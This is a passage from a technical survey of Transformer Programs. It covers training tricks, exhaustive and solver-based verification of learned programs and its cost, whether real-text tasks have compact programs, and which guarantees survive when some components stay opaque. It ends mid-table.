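Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to improve the narrowing itself by gradually replacing Gumbel-Softmax with a function called Sparsemax. Both functions turn scores into weights that add up to one, but Sparsemax can give weak options a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, an ordinary softmax gives weights of 55%, 33% and 12%, while Sparsemax gives 75%, 25% and 0%.

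If an option has zero weight, later layers can't learn to rely on it. But it also gets no training signal in that step, so it can recover only if a later random draw gives it weight again. Lai-Dang and colleagues therefore start with Gumbel-Softmax, while the model is still exploring, and gradually shift to the function that can assign zero weights. They weight Gumbel-Softmax by 1 − *α* and the other function by *α*, where *α* = (*τ*₁ − *τ*)/(*τ*₁ − *τ*₂) rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature *τ* falls from *τ*₁ to *τ*₂.

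Their ablation on frequency ranking also isolates the effect of the transition.

| Attention changes in use | Accuracy without transition | Accuracy with transition | Lines without | Lines with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44% | 73.61% | 1,334 | 920 |
| Position-aware numerical attention | 76.26% | 75.01% | 1,028 | 939 |
| New categorical attention | 77.34% | 78.25% | 896 | 850 |
| Both | 78.62% | 80.80% | 938 | 894 |

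The transition made programs shorter in all four comparisons. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.2, with an average close to zero. Most of these differences are hard to separate from the effect of random starts.

Lai-Dang and colleagues say that using Sparsemax throughout training lowers accuracy, but their ablation doesn't include such a run. They also report only one accuracy for each version, so the ablation doesn't show whether the transition reduces the drop in accuracy from the soft model to the program.

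Lee and colleagues reimplemented the adaptive design and also tested a cyclic schedule, which raises and lowers the temperature three times instead of lowering it once. Raising the temperature again might free choices that settled too early. The table shows token accuracy on frequency ranking for models with four layers of 16 heads.

| Method | Average of five runs | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
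| Original design and schedule | 81.78% | 80.90%, 82.40% |
| Reimplemented adaptive design | 64.98% | 60.13%, 68.91% |
| Cyclic temperature | 55.38% | 47.63%, 59.33% |

The differences are far larger than the variation between runs, but their cause is unclear. The reimplementation combined the transition with both attention changes and altered how the model represents its inputs. The cyclic version started at a temperature of 2 instead of 3. Lee and colleagues say they did not separate the schedule's effect from the data's. They also tested only one task and one model size.

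The published description of the adaptive design also contradicts itself. In the main text, Sparsemax replaces Gumbel-Softmax as the temperature falls. The appendix sets *α* to 1 above *τ*₁ and to 0 below *τ*₂, which would start with Sparsemax and end with Gumbel-Softmax. It is unclear which version Lee and colleagues used, so their result doesn't show that a smooth transition is harmful.

A third method penalizes undecided choices, to push the model toward one option before hardening. On addition, average token accuracy rose from 91.61% to 93.03%, with three of the five runs improving and two getting worse. These models also trained for 500 epochs instead of 250 and on more data, so the penalty may not have caused the gain.

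### Building in part of the solution

Designers can also start the model with part of the solution. In the reversal experiment, Friedman and colleagues went further and set the starting values from a complete program. That is useful for diagnosis, but it only works when the program is already known. A weaker hint, such as starting one head with the rule "read the previous position", would be more practical. No published study appears to have tested this kind of hint in Transformer Programs.

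In *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, Menon and Beloglazov instead gave the network ready-made counts. One addition gives the model, at each position, the count of each symbol so far. Another computes five statistics, such as how often the current symbol occurs in the whole input, and learns which to use. Both leave the rest of the design unchanged. The table shows accuracy for three tasks with a vocabulary of 16 and inputs of up to 16 tokens.

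| Task | Original design | With running counts | With chosen statistics | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 50.89% | 98.14% | 54.41% | 65.64% |
| Sorting | 79.70% | 81.12% | 84.71% | 79.66% |
| Reversal | 41.83% | 44.28% | 38.03% | 39.39% |

Menon and Beloglazov's large gain on double histogram comes from only one random start for each version, and runs of the same design can differ by that much on this task. Friedman and colleagues reached 97.4% at the same size without added counts. With a vocabulary of 8 and the same input length, running counts lowered Menon and Beloglazov's score from 64.48% to 55.56%.

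Reversal barely changed, which fits the experiment with hand-set starting values. A program that reverses strings needs to find the right positions, and counting symbols doesn't help with that.

### Training on the steps of a known program

Shaw and colleagues used a more detailed training signal, called trace supervision. They ran a known ALTA program on every training input and recorded the value of every variable before and after each step. They then trained the feed-forward layers to produce the values after each step from the values before it. Each layer had its own target, so the training signal didn't have to pass back through the whole network.

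They tested this on parity, using three programs. The first two go through the string one position at a time and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. One finds the previous position by its number, and the other looks one place to the left. The third program counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd. Training strings had up to 20 symbols, and test strings had 21 to 40.

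| Program that supplied the steps | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|
| One position at a time, using position numbers | Failed, because training never covered the new positions |
| One position at a time, looking one place to the left | Worked at every tested length |
| Counting all the ones | Worked only if the number of ones had occurred in training |

Transformers trained only on inputs and answers still used the counting approach even when they had enough layers to learn the second program. In this case, training with the detailed signal found a solution that ordinary training missed.

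Shaw and colleagues also worked out when the training examples are enough to determine a program. They call a set of rules minimal if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change at least one output on the training data. They prove that if the rules are minimal, changing any single weight of the compiled feed-forward layers increases a loss that combines errors in the recorded steps with a penalty on large weights. If the rules aren't minimal, this is no longer true, and some weights can change without affecting any answer in the training data.

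A minimal set of rules is therefore a stable stopping point for training, but the proofs don't guarantee that training will reach it. The proofs did correctly predict which parity programs would work on longer strings. For instance, the position-number program contains information about positions 21 to 40 that can't be determined from training strings of 20 symbols.

Trace supervision has two limitations as a remedy for Transformer Programs. First, Shaw and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers and compiled everything else, including the attention. In the reversal experiment, training could already learn the feed-forward part once the attention was right, so the parity results don't show that traces would help with learning the attention, which is harder. Second, the method needs a correct program to supply the steps, so it can test whether a network can learn a known algorithm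 but can't discover one for a task that nobody has solved by hand.

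## What it costs to check a learned program

Lee and colleagues showed that a few learned programs are correct by running them on every permitted input, at most 335,922 in total. The number of inputs rises so fast with vocabulary and length that this method fails for anything close to real text. A logic solver can cover many inputs in one query, but on one small program it took about 100 minutes for inputs of six symbols and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of seven. Reading the code also takes a lot of work, because learned programs for simple puzzles can have thousands of lines.

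### Two ways to check a program

Both methods need a specification of the right answer and a bounded domain, meaning a fixed set of symbols and a maximum length. A positive result applies only within that domain.

The simpler method is enumeration, which runs the program on every input in the domain and compares each answer with the specification.

The other method translates the program and its specification into logical constraints. Lee and colleagues did this with an existing tool, Transformer Program Verification, which uses a general-purpose solver called Z3. Each input symbol becomes an unknown, and each head, lookup table and classifier score becomes a formula over those unknowns. In a counting program, one formula might set a head's output to the number of positions that hold the same symbol. A final constraint requires at least one answer to be wrong. If the solver finds values that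 satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the program is correct on every input of the length checked, but each other length needs its own query.

A mistake in the translation could produce a false result. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the extracted program on every proposed counterexample and accepted only those that the program got wrong. A proof of correctness cannot be checked as simply, so its reliability depends on the translation being correct.

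The specification can also be incomplete. For frequency ranking, the solver's version required every symbol to appear once, in decreasing order of count, but omitted the rule for ties. A program could pass that check and still rank tied symbols wrongly.

### A counting program that passed its test

The histogram program got every answer in its test sample right, but the solver found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4. The correct answer is 7 at every position, and the program returns 6.

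The extracted code shows why. A head correctly counts seven 4s, but the classifier can only choose among the labels in its score table, which run from 1 to 6. Those labels came from the training data, where no example had the label 7.

Random samples can easily miss inputs that consist of one symbol repeated seven times. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs have this form, so if all inputs are equally likely, about 69% of random samples of 20,000 will contain none of them.

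Lee and colleagues then ran a second model, with the same number of layers, heads and modules but different starting weights, on all 335,922 inputs. It got 42 wrong: all six inputs with a count of seven, and 36 of the 216 inputs whose highest count was six. The label 6 was available, so a missing label can't explain those 36 errors. A random test set of 2,000 inputs would contain none of the 42 errors about 78% of the time.

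The successful repair replaced 45% of the training examples with inputs in which one symbol dominated. The complete check of the five retrained models used the hard models, not the Python programs extracted from them.

The classifier scores in one retrained program show how hard it would be to confirm this by reading. For seven copies of 4, the label 7 scores 67.8 and the label 6 scores 54.4. The correct count of seven shifts the scores toward the label 6 by about 16 points. The program gives the right answer only because a later head sums the counts to 49, which shifts the scores toward the label 7 by about 90 points. Someone who read only the counting code could not tell which label would score higher.

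### Why sorting was harder to repair

The selected sorting program also had a perfect test score, but it turned a list of six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Lee and colleagues then added lists in which one number dominates, as they had for the histogram task. With this change, every run sorted all five lists of six identical numbers correctly but failed on more of the other lists.

Only one of the roughly 30 retraining runs produced a correct model. Another run with the same training mixture produced a model that got only one list wrong, and a random test of 2,000 lists would fail to distinguish the two models about 90% of the time.

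The histogram errors all involved counts of six or seven, which made it clear what data to add. The sorting errors had no such common cause, and checking every possible input could find them but not prevent them.

By the end of the study, the selected programs for histogram, sorting and double histogram had no known errors in the domains checked. The programs for the other six tasks each failed on at least one input. The reversal program, for example, had a sequence accuracy of 99.79%, but it returned 3, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3.

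### How quickly the cost grows

With *V* symbols, there are *V*ᴺ possible inputs of length *N*. For length seven, that is 279,936 inputs with six symbols and about 7.8 × 10³² with 50,000. The table shows how long it would take to enumerate them at a billion inputs per second, a generous rate.

| Vocabulary | Length | Number of inputs | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 279,936 | 0.3 milliseconds |
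| 6 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 47 minutes |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| 50,000 | 3 | 125 trillion | 35 hours |
| 50,000 | 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 198 years |
| 50,000 | 7 | 7.8 × 10³² | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ years |

With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, enumeration therefore stops being practical after three tokens.

A solver could in theory be faster than testing every input, since it can rule out large groups of inputs at once. The only published timings for a Transformer Program, from a double histogram program with four layers, each with 16 heads and eight modules, show no such advantage. Lee and colleagues report that the query took 5,923 seconds at length seven, which counts the start marker and six ordinary symbols. There are only 46,656 such inputs, so the solver took about an eighth of a second per input. A graphics card could probably run a model this small on all of them in seconds.

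At length eight, the solver had not finished after eight hours. That is about five times as long as the previous query took, for six times as many inputs, so the result doesn't show whether solver time grows faster than the number of inputs. Lee and colleagues instead ran the extracted program on all 279,936 inputs and found no errors. This did not cover the whole training range, which also included another 1.7 million inputs with one more symbol.

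### Using the structure of the program

Checking can require much less computation if it takes account of how a model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 ordinary transformers with one layer and one head. The models had to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows average results for three kinds of proof.

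| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Further simplifications based on how the model works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than enumeration, but its guarantee is almost five percentage points below the true accuracy. The shorter proofs have to assume the worst case for anything they leave out, such as small irregularities in the weights. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases add up across components, which could make the guarantees useless for larger models.

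Transformer Programs might suit this approach better, because their matching rules and lookup tables contain no small irregularities. Suppose a histogram program used only the count of the current symbol. A checker would have to confirm that the matching rule pairs each symbol with itself and that the classifier gives the right label for each count from 1 to 7. With six symbols, it would check six rows and seven counts instead of 335,922 inputs. With 50,000 symbols, it would check 50,000 rows and the same seven counts. But learned programs are rarely this simple, and in the retrained histogram program several other components also affect the score. No published study appears to have tried such proofs on Transformer Programs.

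Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a short program to replace an attention head in a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The head was the one that mattered most for choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A direct translation for the solver took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt, so the 1,280 prompts in the domain would take about a week. Somani instead fixed each prompt before translating it, which turned most of the computation into constants and left only exact arithmetic. The full set of checks then took 67 seconds.

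This speed comes from checking a fixed list of prompts. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to compare answers on such a list. The logical approach adds guarantees about continuous changes. For example, Somani used it to prove that the answer stays the same if each number in the final internal state changes by up to 0.01. Enumeration can't establish that, because there are infinitely many such changes.

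### Proofs for inputs of any length

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, removed the limit on length. They studied C-RASP, a relative of RASP in which programs accept or reject strings by counting. A program for balanced brackets, for instance, keeps running counts of the opening and closing brackets. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final totals are equal.

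Each C-RASP program is translated into Lustre, a language for control software in which every variable updates step by step. Each count in the program is its previous value plus 0 or 1, so the translation stays the same size however long the input is. The tool Kind 2 then tries to prove that two programs always agree, or that one accepts only strings the other accepts. Tools of this kind can use induction, which proves that a property holds at all lengths by showing that it holds at the first step and that every step preserves it. However, no method can settle every such question about C-RASP programs, so the tool may never reach an answer.

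Jiang and colleagues searched for the programs in this study directly, rather than extracting them from trained transformers. They used simulated annealing, which changes one rule at a time. The search keeps every change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, though less often as a temperature setting falls. The score mainly penalizes wrong answers on the examples and, to a lesser extent, program size. Each search used 1,000 example strings of up to 100 symbols.

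The search classified all its examples correctly for 13 of 18 languages (sets of strings to accept), taking at most about 90 seconds for each. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues started from a correct program and looked for a smaller one that Kind 2 could prove equivalent. This worked for 15 languages within a 300-second limit, and the proofs took 10 to 91 seconds per language. When they combined examples with a partial specification, the search succeeded for 11 languages.

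These programs are far smaller than learned Transformer Programs. The ones that Jiang and colleagues list have between two and 20 rules, and most use two or three symbols. A specification can also go wrong. Their paper defines its majority language as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the listed program accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but a proof of equivalence would not reveal it if the reference program had the same mistake.

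The method doesn't carry over directly to Transformer Programs. Their matching rules list positions one by one, so a program trained on 16 positions has no entry for position 17, and there is nothing to prove about longer inputs. Jiang and colleagues don't know of a way to restrict a transformer so that training produces a C-RASP program.

### Programs too long to read

A program that passes every check may still be too long to understand. Automatic pruning cut the longest of Friedman and colleagues' best programs from 9,975 lines to 892, which makes it easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of inputs to check. These line counts are only a rough guide to complexity, because they include shared library functions and a code formatter splits any line longer than 88 characters.

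Lai-Dang and colleagues count lines differently. They add up the branches and return statements in matching rules, the calls that select and combine positions, and the steps that compute the output scores. On text tasks, they report these changes from the original design to their adaptive one:

| Task | Lines, original | Lines, adaptive | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 5,520 | 827 | −0.6 |
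| Film reviews | 3,972 | 773 | +0.8 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 3,065 | 1,954 | −1.9 |
| News topics | 1,881 | 1,790 | −0.3 |
| Name tagging | 991 | 916 | −0.1 |

Much of the saving comes from rules that send several query values to the same key. In one double histogram program, the original rule has seven branches and the adaptive one has four. The shorter rule is quicker to read but not necessarily more meaningful. It sends positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7 for no obvious reason.

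The definition also leaves out lookup tables, as well as the scores and small gating network that the adaptive design adds to its attention heads. It is applied inconsistently too, since a rule with four branches and another with three both count as seven lines. Lai-Dang and colleagues acknowledge that counts can vary widely between training runs, but they report only one count per design, so a 5% reduction could be chance. The 85% reduction for question types is probably real, at least for the parts they count.

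Line counts matter because a long program can take too much work to understand, even when all its code is available. Lee and colleagues traced why one frequency-ranking program, with 2,145 lines and 96 learned components, gave particular wrong answers, but they did not recover its full ranking algorithm. Friedman and colleagues suggest treating such programs as collections of readable parts instead of single algorithms.

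The parts of a program can be readable even when their combined effect is not. A second frequency-ranking program, with 2,022 lines, gave 1 as the second most common symbol in 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer was 3, but the runner-up was 4. It lost to 1 by less than 0.005 points out of almost 14, so a reader who rounded the totals to two decimal places would see a tie.

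## Whether tasks on real text have compact programs

Transformer Programs match or beat small standard transformers at tagging names and on most of the text classification tasks tried so far. But on three of the four classification tasks, a method that only counts words does almost as well, so these results are weak evidence that a short program could predict or write text. Studies of ordinary transformers suggest that some parts of language processing have compact programs. All of it is unlikely to have one, because a language model also has to store a vast number of facts and exceptions.

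### Results on names, questions, reviews and news

For name tagging, Friedman and colleagues used news sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark. The model classifies each word as part of the name of a person, an organisation, a location or something else, or as not part of a name. The simplest baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data and ignores the rest of the sentence.

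| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

Precision is the share of marked names that are correct, and recall is the share of real names that the model finds. The program's lead over the standard transformer comes almost entirely from recall.

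The baseline for text classification is a bag-of-words model, which adds up evidence from each word and ignores word order. The table shows accuracy on the four tasks.

| Task | Bag of words | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (six) | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
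| News topics (four) | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Only the question task shows a large benefit from anything beyond word counts. The Transformer Program beats the bag of words by 10.8 points on that task, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points on the other three.

Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated these experiments but left out the simple baselines. On name tagging, the original Transformer Program design reached an F1 of 75.8 and their adaptive version 75.1, so the first result holds up well. Their standard transformer reached 66.6, barely above the 66.2 that Friedman and colleagues got by predicting the most common tags. In classification, their Transformer Programs beat the standard transformer on all four tasks, but that transformer scored below the earlier bag-of-words results on three of them. Beating such a weak transformer doesn't show that the restrictions on Transformer Programs are harmless.

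### What these tasks leave out

The standard transformers in both studies were small and learned each task from little data (about 14,000 sentences for name tagging). BERT, a transformer that Google trained on a large amount of general text and released in 2018, reaches an F1 of about 92 on the full name-tagging benchmark. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Friedman and colleagues removed longer sentences and rare words, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 16 points.

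Some of the programs' information about language also came from GloVe vectors, which both studies used to initialize the word codes. These vectors already place words with similar uses close together, which helps a program group countries or surnames. Without them, it would have to learn these groupings from the labels.

The tasks are simple, with inputs of at most 32 or 64 words and a short list of labels to choose from. A classifier can ignore most of a review if a few words reveal the opinion. To predict the next word, a model has to choose from the whole vocabulary at every position, and the right choice may depend on grammar, a name mentioned much earlier or a fact about the world. To generate text, it also has to handle its own earlier mistakes. No published study appears to have trained a decompilable transformer for either task on real text.

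### Many small features instead of one algorithm

The extracted text programs add up many weak pieces of evidence. In the best name tagger, each word position has 23 variables with 32 possible values each: four for the word, one for its place in the sentence, 16 from attention heads and two from feed-forward modules. There are nine possible tags because the scheme distinguishes the first word of a name from the words that continue it. The classifier contains about 23 × 32 × 9 = 6,624 real-valued scores and sums 23 of them to score one tag for one word.

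Friedman and colleagues looked for the features that best separate locations from organisations. Many of the strongest were parts of the word's own code, and others came from neighbouring words. One value of a word variable groups the placeholder for unknown words with "Johnson" and "Morris". The grouping makes sense in news text, where many rare words are names.

The question classifier works in a similar way. In a question that begins "how many people", those three words give the strongest evidence that the answer is a number. One attention head copies part of a word's code from near the start of the question to later positions. One value of that code covers "how", "when", "people" and "date", along with less obvious words such as "for". The head reads position 1, 2, 4 or 5, depending on the current word's group. This rule is readable but has no clear linguistic meaning.

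The classifiers average over all the words, so a text's score is the average of one score per word. A bag-of-words model also adds up one score per word. The attention heads and modules can adjust each word's score to its context, but this hardly improves accuracy on three of the four tasks.

This structure probably also makes text programs easier to train than programs for reversal or addition. A feature that detects "at" before a word is useful even if every other feature is poor, so training can improve it separately. In the reversal program, the second attention head is useless until the earlier module has learned to subtract. Success on text labels therefore doesn't show that training could find a long chain of dependent steps in language.

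### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

Another way to look for compact programs is to start with a transformer trained without restrictions. Huang and colleagues rewrite such a model in Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), a version of RASP that uses weighted averages, as ordinary transformers do, instead of hard attention.

The rewriting gives a separate variable to every route that information can take through the network. The first two variables are the token and the position. A head in the first layer can make four comparisons: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. D-RASP writes each comparison separately and adds their scores to get the head's attention weights. The head then gathers token and position information separately, which creates two new variables. Heads in the next layer can read all the variables created so far.

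The number of variables therefore multiplies with every layer. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, which makes five times as many. If the feed-forward layer also gets one operation per variable, the total doubles to ten times as many. Heads compare every pair of variables, so the number of lines grows about a hundredfold per layer. The table follows from Huang and colleagues' formula.

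| Layers, with four heads each | Variables at the end | Lines in the full program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like the smallest GPT-2, the same formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines, far too many to store.

Huang and colleagues prune the model without ever writing out the full program. They first remove whole connections between heads and layers, then split the remaining connections into separate routes and prune again. Each connection has an adjustable mask. Training pushes the masks toward zero while keeping the pruned model's predictions close to the original's, and a learned constant replaces the information from each removed connection.

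Pruning the one-layer and four-layer models that find the most frequent character in a string leaves equivalent three-line programs. The first line averages all the tokens to get each character's share of the string, the second turns these shares into scores, and the third converts the scores into a prediction.

Line counts don't include the size of the tables inside each line. A single D-RASP comparison between tokens can contain a number for every pair of tokens, just as a matching rule does. In the final programs, named operations such as "the key equals the query" replaced 34% of the comparisons between positions, 30% of the steps that produce output scores and 19% of the feed-forward operations.

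### Which models turned out to have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs, since a model that had learned a collection of special cases rather than a general method should fail on them. They counted a match on at least 90% of inputs as success, a threshold they say they chose by common sense.

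The table shows results for the model that did best on long inputs in each task. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple patterns.

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The models for five languages in the second row generalised, but this method couldn't decompile them into short programs. It couldn't replace their normalisation steps with linear ones.

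The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. At training lengths, the addition model got only 50% of its answers right and the parity model got 94% right. These two failures are better evidence about learning than about compact programs, because a model that hasn't learned a task can't contain a correct program for it.

The link between generalisation and short programs also weakens when models are retrained from different random starting weights. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, Huang and colleagues decompiled two of ten retrained models, although none of the ten generalised well. On copying strings without repeated pairs of symbols, all ten models generalised, but they could decompile only seven.

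A further experiment is more informative about real text. Huang and colleagues took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and looked for short programs that had to match them only at training lengths. The method found such programs for three of the models. It still found none for the other three, despite their near-perfect accuracy at those lengths. For five of the six models, a different model trained on the same task did yield a short program.

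A task can have a compact program even if a particular accurate model doesn't use it. Failing to decompile a language model therefore wouldn't, by itself, prove that language has no compact program.

### Poor training or a language too varied for short programs

One possible explanation for the lack of larger text programs is that compact programs exist but current architectures and training methods can't find them. Friedman and colleagues consider training the main problem.

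Their evidence is that training fails to find programs people can write by hand, such as one for string reversal, but nobody has a reference program for predicting the next word. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that it is difficult to write a complete symbolic algorithm for that task. Searching the network for the parts that matter may not help either, because the search could return the entire model.

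The other explanation is that language is too varied for any short program to capture. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the model's training data covers so much grammar and world knowledge.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) goes further, arguing that symbolic rules are not enough to master natural language and are necessary only in limited cases, if at all. Variables in a mathematical or programming rule accept anything of the right type, but patterns in language often restrict what can fill their slots in less predictable ways. For example, English speakers say that something drives them crazy, mad or up the wall, but rarely that it drives them happy.

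This is a good argument against a small set of general rules, but a weaker one against programs, because a program can include a lookup table of the words that fit each pattern. Any transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length can in principle be written as a table, so the question is how long the program has to be.

Facts set a lower limit on that length. A program that can name the capital of every country must store them all, because no algorithm can derive "Canberra" from "Australia". A language model stores many such facts, along with spellings, idioms and irregular verbs, so the second explanation is more convincing for language models as a whole, even if training also fails to find some programs that do exist.

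A long program could still be understandable if its length came mostly from facts, just as people can understand how a dictionary works without reading every entry. It would be hard to understand if its rules for combining words were as numerous and irregular as its facts. Measurements on ordinary language models give some idea of how often simple rules are enough.

### How much explicit rules can reproduce

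One approach compares a model's predictions with rules based on n-grams, short sequences of words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites Nguyen (2024), who matched a model's top prediction with such a rule at best 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset and how the rule was chosen.

This share is high, but it isn't the accuracy of a working program, because the method picks the best rule for each prediction separately, while a program would need a way to choose the rule in advance. The rules also rely on word sequences from the training data, so a short description such as "use the most common continuation" depends on an enormous table. And matching only the top prediction ignores the probabilities the model gives to all other words.

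Hayes, Li and Andreas (*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, 2026) instead tried to describe individual attention heads. They recorded where each head attended in simple children's stories and had another language model write a Python function that predicts this pattern from the text. After one round of corrections, they had 1,664 programs, one for every head in GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT. They then searched these programs for the one that best matched each head.

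The match score is the attention that the head and the program have in common, divided by the total that either assigns. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first word and 20% on another, while the program puts all of its attention on the first word. They share 0.8 out of a total of 1.2, so the score is 67%, even though the program completely misses the head's attention to the other word.

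The main text gives average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix lists lower averages for the first two, 61% and 67%, without explaining the difference. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for another head. This suggests many programs describe common patterns, such as attending to the first word, rather than behavior specific to one head.

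Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in three of the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. They could replace up to 30% or 40% of the heads without much loss on multiple-choice questions.

However, many of those heads contributed little in the first place. In TinyLlama, deleting the same heads raised perplexity about as much as replacing them with programs, until roughly a quarter were gone. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. On the multiple-choice questions, though, deletion worked as well as the programs in GPT-2 until about half the heads were gone. The fairest test of the programs is therefore how they perform when they replace more than the easily removed heads. There they do better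 than deletion, but the losses they cause also grow.

These programs also replace only the attention pattern of each head. The original weights still determine what the head copies, and all the feed-forward layers are unchanged. Some programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library that typically uses trained models to analyze grammar. A short Python function that calls it may therefore depend on a second network that nobody has decompiled.

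The rules that Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 accumulate exceptions even in the model's first layer. One feature follows a simple pattern and activates at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. Another activates at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but the word "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses it. For features with such a distractor, 5% to 25% of the passages that fit the simple pattern also contained one.

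### Smaller programs inside a language model

Huang and colleagues suggest that language models may contain compact sub-programs for particular tasks, even if no compact program describes the whole model. Induction heads, which occur in real language models, are the best-known candidate. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying strings without repeated tokens uses the same two steps as induction heads.

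Sun and Toneva looked for other candidates by comparing how GPT-2 predicts certain kinds of tokens with how it identifies parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Their method changes components that don't matter for a task to produce variants that should use the same algorithm. It then tests whether the similarity of internal states can distinguish one task's variants from the other's. A score of 1 means the two sets can't be distinguished this way, which suggests that the tasks share an algorithm.

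The similarity score across all tokens was 0.48. Articles and prepositions scored about the same, but sentence-ending marks and closing brackets or quotation marks scored clearly higher. Predicting these marks depends heavily on grammar and on which brackets or quotations are still open, so they are plausible places to look for short programs. Somani's short replacement for a GPT-2 head also concerned closing quotation marks. But the similarity scores don't supply a program, and identifying parts of speech may require a long list of words and exceptions.

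A second experiment suggests that some sub-programs don't get more complicated in larger models. Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to use the same algorithm, which agrees with earlier studies of their components. Those studies also found that larger models spread the algorithm over more components, so the program might stay short but become harder to extract.

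All these candidates cover narrow tasks with a clear right answer. To test how far they extend, researchers could train decompilable transformers of increasing size to predict the next word in simple stories and compare them with ordinary transformers. They could measure how fast the rules and tables grow as predictions improve, and how much of that growth consists of facts. If most new rules applied to only a few sentences each, better training alone would not produce a compact program.

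## Which guarantees survive when some components stay opaque

When some components of a transformer are opaque, we can still tell which variables each module reads, but we can't fully describe those components or anything that depends on them. We can still prove some properties if there are few enough inputs to test them all, or if the opaque components can change the result by only a limited amount. Designs that give up full decompilation to handle real text or code offer much weaker guarantees.

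### Four separate guarantees

Decompilation can provide four guarantees, and each can hold or fail without the others. The simplest Transformer Program, which finds the number that followed a letter earlier in a string, provides all four.

| Guarantee | Meaning | In the letter-number program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The code gives the same answer as the network on every input | The Python code and the hard model always agree |
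| Complete listing | A reader can see everything that each module does | There are two matching rules with ten rows each and a table of scores |
| Known inputs | The design fixes which variables each module reads | The second head reads only the token and the first head's output |
| Bounded proof | Someone can prove a property for every input in a stated domain | There are at most 279,620 strings to check |

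An ordinary transformer can have a bounded proof without being readable. Gross and colleagues, for example, established the accuracy of small opaque models by running them on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Exact match is also easy to get by itself, because a program that runs the network's own weights will always agree with the network, so exact match explains something only when combined with a complete listing.

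### The original design is already mixed

In slides about their 2023 paper, Friedman and colleagues call the two parts of a Transformer Program a "discrete feature extractor" and a "continuous feature classifier". Even the discrete part contains small neural networks, one in each feed-forward module.

These networks are harmless because the conversion procedure replaces each one with a complete lookup table. Each module must also output a single category, so the real numbers inside it never reach another module.

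The classifier is different because its weights stay real numbers and it takes every variable as input. In Friedman and colleagues' best name tagger, the 23 variables at each word have about 4 × 10³⁴ possible combinations, far too many for a lookup table. But the classifier only adds up one score per variable, and its 6,624 scores describe it completely. So a component can use real numbers without being opaque, as long as its rule is simple enough to write down.

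The classifier also comes last, so no other module uses its real-valued output. Exact match still requires the code to add the scores precisely, because two labels can have nearly equal scores.

### When an opaque component can become a table

Consider a program with three modules, in which every categorical variable has eight values:

- Module A is a neural network.
- Module B reads A's output and the current token.
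- Module C reads the current token and its position.

C never reads anything from A, so its table has 64 rows whatever A does. For A and B, the result depends on what A reads and writes.

| A reads | A writes | Table for A | Table for B |
|---|---|---|---|
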